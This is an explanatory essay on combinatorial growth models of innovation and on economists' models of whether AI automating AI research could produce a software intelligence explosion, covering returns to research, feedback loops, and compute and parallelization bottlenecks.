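The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned the idea into an equation for M, the number of kinds of goods in the economy:

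M(t+1) = M(t) + P × [α₁ × M + α₂ × C(M,2) + α₃ × C(M,3) + …]

C(M,2) is the number of pairs of goods and C(M,3) is the number of triples. P and the α's set the chance that an attempt produces a useful new good, which is smaller for larger combinations. The first term in the brackets covers changes to a single good, such as a better axe. The second covers combinations of two goods, such as the airplane, which combined a glider with an internal combustion engine.

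*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) shows how fast the number of objects grows if every combination of two or more succeeds. Two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. This count includes the same combinations again at every step, but removing the repeats hardly slows the growth. The sequence becomes 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17.

If combinations rarely succeed, the number of goods grows very slowly for a long time before it explodes. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, proved that in a continuous-time version where no goods disappear, the number of goods is certain to reach infinity in finite time. Their example starts with 10 goods, and each additional good in a combination makes it 100 times less likely to succeed. The number of goods then reaches infinity after about 242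 time steps on average. By their formula, going from 10 goods to 100 takes about 195 steps, from 100 to 200 takes 32, from 200 to 400 takes 13, and from 400 to infinity takes less than two.

Goods can also fall out of use, as carriages did after the car arrived. When Steel and colleagues gave each good a 1% chance of disappearing at every step, the goods died out in three of ten simulations and their number exploded in the other seven.

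### A curve that fits too easily

Koppl and colleagues use the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their view, people had been tinkering in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years, and a takeoff was bound to happen somewhere eventually. They see no need to attribute it to any special feature of eighteenth-century England.

Their evidence is a single series, world output from AD 1 to 2015. They chose the values of the model's nine parameters to give a reasonable fit. They also took population from historical estimates, so some of the sharp bend in output comes from the population data rather than the equation. Their choice of 50 or 88 distinct goods in the world in AD 1 looks odd, because Steel and colleagues suggest that people in Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier.

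The date of the takeoff is also a weak test, because it depends on a success rate that nobody has measured. In one set of simulations by Cortês and colleagues, cutting that rate from 1% to 0.01% delayed the takeoff from step 85 to step 7,800. Steel and colleagues claim only that the history of tools fits their model "at least qualitatively". They concede that changes outside the model, such as mass production and international transport, could explain the same curve.

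A bigger problem is that the growth rate should have kept rising after the takeoff, but US output per person has grown at a steady rate since 1870. Cortês and colleagues do have a version that allows for steady growth, in which improvements to single objects produce exponential growth until combinations suddenly take over. The curve shows essentially no sign of the change beforehand, and they consider its timing almost impossible to predict. This version fits a century of steady growth, but it would fit another century of it equally well, so it is of little use for forecasting.

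In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) apply the theory to several kinds of data, choosing a different form of the equation for each. If only pairs combine, the equation becomes the hyperbola that Kremer used for population. But neither of their series on invention shows the explosion that the simple equation predicts. They found that the number of US patents has grown roughly exponentially since about 1860, and that the number of technology codes, the categories that patent offices use to classify inventions, grew only linearly until 1980.

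### More ideas than anyone can test

The adjacent-possible equation leaves out researchers. Cortês and colleagues mention a version in which the number of inventors limits the number of inventions, but leave it for future work. The economist Martin Weitzman had built a model around a similar limit twenty years earlier, in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compares research to an agricultural station that develops new plants by crossing existing varieties.

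Suppose such a station has 100 varieties, and 1% of crosses produce a useful new one. Testing all 4,950 pairs yields about 50 new varieties. If the staff test every untried pair each year, the next four years yield about 62, 112, 300 and 1,420. But the last year requires 142,000 crosses. If the staff can make only 5,000 crosses a year, they get about 50 new varieties every year, however many untried pairs remain.

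*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that Weitzman's economy goes through both stages. At first people can investigate every possible new idea, so progress accelerates as the possibilities multiply. Eventually there are more possibilities than people can investigate, and research effort limits the rate of progress. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn them into something usable. Once effort is the limit, doubling the number of untested ideas doesn't speed up progress. If we measure technology by the number of varieties, the station with a fixed staff has a β of 1, and its number of varieties grows linearly.

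US patents fit this account fairly well. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas found that the share of patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied technology codes in over 200 years of US patents and found that new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate relative to refinements of old ones, even though entirely new codes had become much rarer. The two findings differ on the trend, but neither suggests that combinations are running out. The number of possible combinations grows far faster than patenting, which depends on how much research people do. If the share of patents with new combinations is roughly constant, the number of new combinations grows only as fast as patenting.

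### Only the best recipe counts

A combination also has to be good. When the economist Paul Romer presented calculations of the number of possible combinations, George Akerlof reportedly asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Charles Jones builds a growth model around this objection in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022).

In Jones's model, each combination of ingredients is a recipe whose quality is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and people use only the best recipe they have found. After they have tested K recipes, the chance that the next one is better than all of them is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. How much the best recipe improves as K grows depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good recipes become rare.

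With an exponential tail, the chance that a recipe's quality exceeds x is e^(−x). Each additional unit of quality makes a recipe about 2.7 times as rare, so the best of K recipes has a quality of about the natural logarithm of K. Going from 10 components to 20 multiplies the number of combinations by about a thousand but only doubles the best quality, from about 7 to 14. With a Pareto tail of exponent 2, the chance is 1/x², so a recipe that is twice as good is only four times as rare. The best quality is then about the square root of K, and the same ten extra components raise it from 32 to 1,024.

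The table extends the example to other distributions. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has the thinnest tail. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve.

| Distribution of quality | Best find, 10 components | Best find, 20 components | Best find, 40 components | Growth if people add the same number of components each year | Growth if the number of components grows exponentially |
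|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | slower than linear | linear |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 | slower than linear | exponential, at half the rate of components |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.9 | 27.7 | linear | exponential, at the rate of components |
| Lognormal | 22 | 117 | 1,150 | between linear and exponential | superexponential |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million | exponential | superexponential |

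The last column shows Jones's main result. With a normal or exponential tail, good recipes become rare so quickly that progress would be slower than exponential even if the number of tests grew exponentially. But if the number of components grows exponentially, the number of combinations grows so much faster that it offsets the rising difficulty, and progress is exponential but no faster.

In Jones's model, researchers add components according to an equation like the idea production function, and in the long run the number of components grows exponentially only if the number of researchers does. Like his 1995 model, this one gives steady growth as long as the research workforce keeps growing.

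The tail also determines β. If each unit of research effort adds the same number of components, β is 2 with a normal tail, 1 with an exponential tail and 0 with a Pareto tail. So even a Pareto tail gives only exponential growth when effort is constant. For the growth rate to rise, research effort must grow, existing components must make it easier to add new ones, or the tail must be thicker than Pareto. If the number of components grows exponentially and the tail is Pareto, growth is superexponential but not hyperbolic.

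The shape of the tail also depends on how we measure quality. If quality has a Pareto tail, its logarithm has an exponential one. Jones measures a recipe's quality by how much output a worker can produce with it, which is the appropriate measure for economic growth.

### Inferring the tail from patents

Nobody can observe the tail directly, because people rarely record the combinations they reject and have never tried most of the others. Jones looks for indirect evidence in the number of patents. He treats a patent as a recipe that beats the best one so far. After people have tested K recipes, the next one has about a 1 in K chance of doing that. If the number of tested recipes grows by a constant percentage each year, the number of new records per year stays constant. If the number of tested recipes instead doubles with every new component, and the number of components grows exponentially,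 the number of new records per year grows exponentially.

In an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, the number of tests grows exponentially and quality has a Pareto tail, so a constant flow of patents sustains steady economic growth. This seemed to fit the facts in 1997, since US inventors had received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and the US patent office granted 390,000 in all. Jones says Kortum's model would imply that economic growth had become about eight times as fast, which hasn't happened.

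Patent counts alone indicate how fast the number of tested recipes grows, but not how thick the tail of recipe quality is, because the chance that the Kth recipe sets a record is 1/K for any distribution. To infer the thickness of the tail, we also have to use the fact that economic growth has been steady. If people tested combinations as fast as patent counts imply, and quality had a Pareto tail, growth should already have exploded. It hasn't, so a thinner tail is more likely.

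This inference depends on the patent data, and changes in the law since the 1980s may have made patents easier to get. Jones therefore also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers identified by comparing the text of each patent with earlier and later ones. The yearly number rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, but it was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980 and then rose sharply, largely because of computers. Jones also cites the growth of academic publications, which may reflect research effort more than discovery. By contrast, Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed, which fits Kortum's model better.

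Jones's model also requires researchers to evaluate a huge number of recipes. The 21st component adds about a million combinations, and the 41st adds about a trillion. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad ideas at once, much as chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line. In the simplest version of his model, the number of record-breaking ideas per researcher stays constant, so each researcher would have to study only a fixed number of them closely. Such quick dismissal is plausible for a recipe like chicken ice cream but less so for a new drug, whose faults may not appear until patients take it. If each researcher can test only a fixed number of recipes, as in Weitzman's model, and the distribution of recipe quality has an exponential tail, then exponential growth in research effort produces only linear progress.

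### What AI could change

AI could relax Weitzman's limit by making it easier to find and test promising combinations. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) model AI as a tool that helps researchers predict which combinations of existing knowledge are worth pursuing. However, as Jones points out, they rule out explosive growth by assuming that the elasticity of new ideas with respect to possible combinations falls towards zero.

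Without an assumption like this, even a tiny elasticity would cause an explosion. Suppose that 1% more combinations always yielded 0.01% more new ideas per year. Every 100 additional components would then double the flow of new ideas. Since each idea becomes a component, the next 100 would arrive in about half the time, and growth would reach infinity at a finite date. Their model therefore can't show whether AI would cause an explosion, because the answer depends on an elasticity they chose in advance.

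The value of cheaper testing also depends on the shape of the tail, which is unknown. Suppose AI lets researchers test a billion recipes for the former cost of a million. With an exponential tail, the best find improves from about 14 to 21, or by half. Another thousandfold reduction in cost would again add about 7, a gain of only a third. With a Pareto tail of exponent 2, each reduction would make the best find about 32 times as good. A single large fall in testing costs would produce one jump in technology, but continuing acceleration would require costs to keep falling, perhaps because AI also improves AI.

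Unlike testing more recipes, predicting which ones are good requires some pattern in their quality. Jones assumes for simplicity that recipes are independent, even when they share most of their ingredients. If that were true, AI could learn nothing from past tests about which new recipes are good. In reality, similar recipes probably tend to have similar quality, and a prediction tool would use that pattern. Jones leaves this complication for later work.

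Some early evidence suggests that AI can find such patterns. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) treats the first patent to combine two technology codes as a step into the adjacent possible, and reports that language contains traces of such steps before they appear in the patent record. However, forecasting which combinations people will patent is easier than finding valuable ones they would have missed, and a first combination of two codes may be worthless.

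AI would not change which recipes work. If a model narrows 10,000 candidate drugs to a shortlist of 100, chemists can skip 99% of the laboratory tests, but the best drug on the shortlist can't be better than the best of the original 10,000. Researchers could use the saved effort to search a larger set, but how much their best find improved would again depend on the tail of the distribution.

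## What happens when AI does the research that improves AI?

If AI did the research that improves AI, each advance would add to the effort behind the next one. A similar loop ran in farming societies, where better technology fed more potential inventors. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how the loop could return within a single industry. They call the result a software-driven intelligence explosion if it comes from better software alone. Whether the loop speeds up depends on λ and β, as in any other field of research.

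### The threshold

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If engineers halve the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research effort R is proportional to A. Substituting this into the idea production function and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. A rise in A adds research effort, which raises the growth rate with strength λ. It also leaves harder ideas to find, which lowers the growth rate with strength β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A does. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

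When research effort is constant, growth accelerates only if β is negative, so automating research makes acceleration much easier. The threshold for acceleration is still higher than the one-third that farming societies needed, because a 1% gain in efficiency is enough to run only 1% more AI researchers.

R is less certain to be proportional to A when software progress reduces the computing power needed to train AI, rather than to run it. A company can then train a more capable system with the same computing power, but nobody knows how many copies of the old system would match the new one. Chan and colleagues assume that effective research effort still rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

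*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on those tasks. A model that merges the two implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If greater numbers can't make up for less ability, running more copies of an AI helps less than the merged model implies, and making the copies more capable helps more.

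Automation could also speed up AI progress by adding a huge number of researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI takes no more computing to run than current systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands.

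Such an influx could matter even if r is below 1. Suppose that λ is 0.6, β is 0.8 and efficiency has been tripling every year. If research effort suddenly rises a thousandfold, progress becomes about 63 times as fast. The pace then halves within a month, but by then efficiency has risen 32-fold, which would have taken about three years at the old pace. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an intelligence explosion, yet in this example a single large jump in effort produces years of progress in weeks without such acceleration. The example assumes that no shortage of computing for experiments, or of any other input, holds the new researchers back.

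### How quickly the pace could rise

The value of r determines whether the pace rises, but not how quickly. Since the growth rate g is proportional to A^(λ−β), g itself grows by a percentage rate of (λ−β) × g. Solving this equation gives the time until the pace of progress has multiplied by k:

t = (1 − 1/k) / (g × (λ−β))

Here g is the growth rate at the start. If efficiency triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the growth rate rises tenfold after 0.9 / (1.10 × 0.2), or about 4.1 years. By then efficiency has risen 100,000-fold, compared with about 90-fold at the original pace. The formula has efficiency reaching infinity less than six months later, so some limit must stop the process before then.

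The table shows how other exponents change the result when efficiency initially triples every year.

| λ | β | r | Pace doubles after | Pace is tenfold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 years | 8.2 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | never | never |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | never (halves after 4.6 years) | never |

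Doubling both λ and β leaves r unchanged but halves the time. Predicting the date of an intelligence explosion therefore requires an estimate of λ or β as well as r.

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which means that each doubling of efficiency makes progress 1.31 times as fast and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Becoming ten times as fast takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, all nine take about 17 months.

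Chan and colleagues' r is 1.39, slightly lower than the 1.5 in the four-year example, but they get there almost three times as fast. Raising λ−β from 0.2 to 0.39 cuts the time from 4.1 years to 2.1. Starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months, instead of the 7.6 months that yearly tripling implies, cuts it further, to 15 months. Their time is two months longer than that because they let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months, even though the pace is already rising.

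A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery about 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues themselves expect additional researchers to duplicate one another's work. An analysis of many earlier estimates, cited by Erdil and colleagues, found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the same calculation would give about 32 months.

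The 17-month estimate also leaves out any sudden influx of AI researchers, since the calculation starts from today's pace. Including one would shorten the time. But with λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in research effort would immediately make progress about 16,000 times as fast, which hardly anyone would believe. A λ fitted to the ordinary growth of a research field therefore probably doesn't apply to a jump that large.

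### Loops with several steps

The threshold of r = 1 applies only if AI supplies all the research effort and effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for the more general case. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if

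r × (elasticity of research effort to capabilities) × (elasticity of capabilities to efficiency) > 1

Suppose r is 1.5, a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable adds 0.5% to research effort. The product is 0.6, below the threshold of 1, so progress slows down, even though it would accelerate under full automation. With r at 1.5, progress accelerates only if the product of the other two elasticities is more than two-thirds. One weak step can therefore keep the loop below the threshold even when the others are strong.

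This condition does not depend on the unit used to measure capabilities, which matters because capabilities, like technology, have no natural unit. If an analyst switches to a scale on which every percentage gain is twice as large, the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency doubles and the elasticity of research effort to capabilities halves, so the two changes cancel.

The hardest elasticity to measure is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from AI companies' budgets. If a company divides its research spending efficiently, 1% more of any input raises total research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. If running AI systems that do research takes up 10% of the budget, 1% more of them adds about 0.1% to effort. The effect of more capable systems also depends on how many old ones each new one is worth.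 Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what companies spend on running AI for research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold in terms of development cycles. It uses the number of equally large improvements that one improvement leads to in the next cycle, which works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Progress amplifies itself if this number is above 1, and the effect dies away if it is below 1. No particular level of AI capability guarantees a number above 1.

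In the model, the whole industry could also cross the threshold even if no single company does. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads to 0.6 further improvements there and, because ideas leak, 0.5 at the other. Neither company could keep accelerating on its own discoveries, but together they get 1.1 new improvements from each old one. An estimate based on a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

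### Chips, other research and reinvested output

Better AI could also help design chips, and its earnings could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network in which progress and automation in one field of research make other fields more productive. Higher output also finances more research. In the model, growth becomes superexponential if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

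Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth separately can do so together. Suppose, for example, that AI's capacity to do research rises by 1%. If r for AI software is 0.7, software efficiency eventually rises by 0.7%. If AI does 5% of chip research, effort there rises by 0.05%. Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 5 for chip density, so chips eventually improve by about 0.25%. If the additional AI also raises output enough to pay for 0.1% more chips, the three gains together raise research capacity by about another 1.05%. Each 1% increase then leads to a further increase of more than 1%, so growth accelerates, whereas with software research alone it would slow down.

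Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that quantities such as economic output and automated research labour go to infinity in a finite time. The 5% is the more striking assumption, because it suggests that an explosion wouldn't require robots or AI scientists to take over most of the economy. But the simulation's inputs include full automation of software research, so the result isn't evidence that this will happen or when. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

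The condition for acceleration is little help in predicting timing, which depends on how long each loop takes. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, but new chips depend on factories that take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the software loop, but they point out that a version of the economic loop already operates inside AI companies, which can buy more chips as better models bring in revenue. Most of the money still comes from investors, so for now this loop depends more on investors' expectations of AI than on its earnings.

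### What are the returns to AI research?

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the returns to AI research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measuring effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They found that AI software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing, which implies an r above 1. They concluded that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

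Cunningham and colleagues count computing as well as people as research effort, and get an r of about 1. They take algorithmic efficiency to be tripling every year, which is about as fast as the staff of leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips have grown. The result depends heavily on the efficiency figure. With the same growth in effort, r would be about 0.8 or 2.1 under two of the other estimates they list, which are respectively 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models and tenfold a year for all software improvements together.

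Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r only if both have been steady for some time, so Erdil and colleagues recommend this method only for rough calculations. With more data, researchers can fit the idea production function, allowing for random shocks and for sudden jumps like the one in chess programs in 2020. The estimate of r for software from chess engine data is about 1, which is the threshold.

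The estimate of r depends on what counts as research effort, and better statistics don't settle that. For computer chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who studies game-playing programs. A narrow group usually grows faster because it starts small. If efficiency grows by 30% a year, the narrow group by 30% and the broad one by 10%, then r is 1 using the narrow group and 3 using the broad one. The data usually don't show which count is right. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort fits significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

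The most direct evidence on AI comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured effort by the number of different authors who had published papers in a subfield. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues took their λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 from the averages of these estimates.

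Those ranges allow very different outcomes. With λ at 1.40 and efficiency now doubling every 4.5 months, an r of 3.2 would make progress ten times as fast in about six months, while an r of 0.7 would halve the pace in about a year. If one accepts the model, the central estimates make acceleration under full automation more likely than not, but they are far from proving it.

The agreement between these papers is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because some of them share authors. Whitfill is one of Cunningham's co-authors, and Eth and Davidson are among Chan's. The studies also rely on similar records of a young field, mostly from years when money, researchers and computing were all growing rapidly at the same time.

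### Why the returns could change

That simultaneous growth makes it hard to tell how much researchers contributed to the progress. Suppose that each year efficiency triples, the number of researchers doubles and computing for experiments triples. Comparing efficiency with researchers alone gives an r of about 1.6. But if researchers and computing contribute equally to effort, total effort grows about 2.4-fold a year and r is about 1.2. If AI then multiplied the researchers while computing stayed fixed, effort would grow only half as fast in percentage terms as the number of researchers, and the strength of the loop would be about 0.6, well below the threshold.

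Some software advances may also have worked only because computing power was growing. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but much smaller gains in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have looked for methods suited to very large models because they expected to have more computing power. With a fixed supply, they might look for other methods and find them. We can't tell from historical data how well that search would go.

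Other gaps in the data could mean that r is higher than the estimates suggest. Most estimates measure only the initial training of models, leaving out later training and better software for using tools. They also use the cost of training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using a trained system. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether research brings similar returns on both measures. Gains in capability might also add more to research effort than the simple model assumes, if one brilliant researcher can do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

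Counting authors can bias the estimate of r if people in neighbouring fields also contribute to progress. The estimate will be too high if their numbers grow faster than those of the listed authors, because the count then understates the growth of effort, and too low if they grow more slowly.

Even if an estimate of r is correct for the past, it might not hold once AI automates the research. Chan and colleagues calculate that efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks by the time progress was ten times as fast, but they note that economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. They also accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

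Experiments inside AI companies could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though less so if AI labour replaced human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would at least separate the effects of researchers and computing, which grew together in the historical data.

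## What could slow or stop the feedback from AI to AI research?

AI could supply AI research with almost unlimited thinking, but researchers also need chips and time to test their ideas. Two inputs are substitutes if enough of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if making one abundant helps only until the other runs short. Most arguments that the feedback will stall depend on thinking being a complement to something scarcer.

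Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 on planning, coding and analysis and 10 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does that work instantly, the project still takes ten days, so the speedup can never exceed tenfold. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

Researchers can adapt to limited computing power, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily thinking can replace computing. More thinking can speed up progress without limit if the elasticity is above 1, even when the number of experiments stays fixed, but there is a ceiling if it is below 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson shows that with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent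 AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If thinking and computing start with equal weight, the ceiling is about 500-fold at an elasticity of 0.9, 16-fold at 0.8 and twofold at 0.5.

A ceiling rules out endless acceleration, but research at 30 times today's pace would still fit ten years of current progress into four months. Better AI may also raise the ceiling. If it cut the ten days of waiting to one, the project could go up to 100 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models a similar effect, in which tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research, but their share shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) likewise argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining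 bottlenecks are.

### Computing for experiments

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, computing per employee rose by about 2.6%. An elasticity of 2.6 would mean that computing is not a serious bottleneck.

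However, researchers may have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on how many of these near-frontier experiments a company could run with its computing power. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and they estimated the elasticity at −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

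The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates under full automation whenever r is above 1. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits research effort, and growth can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative. A negative β would mean that human researchers could have started such acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

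One reply is that better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, the two inputs grow at the same rate, and it no longer matters whether they are complements. But this works only if researchers can keep experimenting on models of the same capability. If they must test ideas near the frontier, better software makes the frontier models more capable, and each experiment uses as many chips as before. Researchers would then have to learn more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but nobody knows how far this can go.

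Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates deserves much weight. They have only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, the ratio that a press report gave for OpenAI's spending in 2024. But an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues for the same year puts about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in experiments and 10% in final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would affect the elasticities only if the true ratio varied. The assumption is especially damaging for the second estimate, because it means that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

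The answer may also differ between problems. As with the recipes in Charles Jones's model, AI can skip tests only where good designs follow a pattern. Cunningham makes this point in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025).

### Gains that appear only at scale

Progress may depend on growth in training runs as well as in experiments. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without particular improvements. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

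Larger gains came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers. The advantage of transformers grew with scale, from about 8-fold to 29-fold in the experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to 352-fold for 2023 training runs. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that they could reconstruct.

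If so, some apparent progress in algorithms is really growth in computing. Suppose a company trained the same modern kind of transformer every year, with more computing each time but no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

Estimates of r from past progress would then be too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues take Gundlach's results to imply that small-scale efficiency grew only about 1.5-fold a year. If research effort tripled each year, that gives an r of about 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

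capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, and after that they add nothing until the company gets more chips.

A shortage of computing could also make improvements to algorithms harder to find. A method that works far better in large runs may look unremarkable in small ones, so researchers may not recognise it without a test that uses a lot of computing. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most in large runs take the most computing to find and validate.

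Gundlach and colleagues' results are good evidence that past efficiency gains depended on scale, but weaker evidence that future gains must too. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might turn to methods that suit small runs. The extrapolation is also uncertain, because the models tested had at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and more careful tuning might have made LSTMs look better at large scale. The study ends in 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts.

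### Too many researchers for one problem

Under the idea production function, a company can reach any pace of progress by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

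Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever helps people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. There are three cases:

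- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual threshold for r still applies.
- If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency lets a company run 1% more AI researchers, but raises the number it can usefully employ by only p%. Growth then accelerates only if p × r is above 1. If r is 1.4, p must be above about 0.7.

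Nobody has measured p, and historical data may not help much. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to coordinate them, so the effects of the second limit have rarely been visible. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental results immediately. But copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI systems to think more differently from one another than people do.

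### Data and training time

AI models have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

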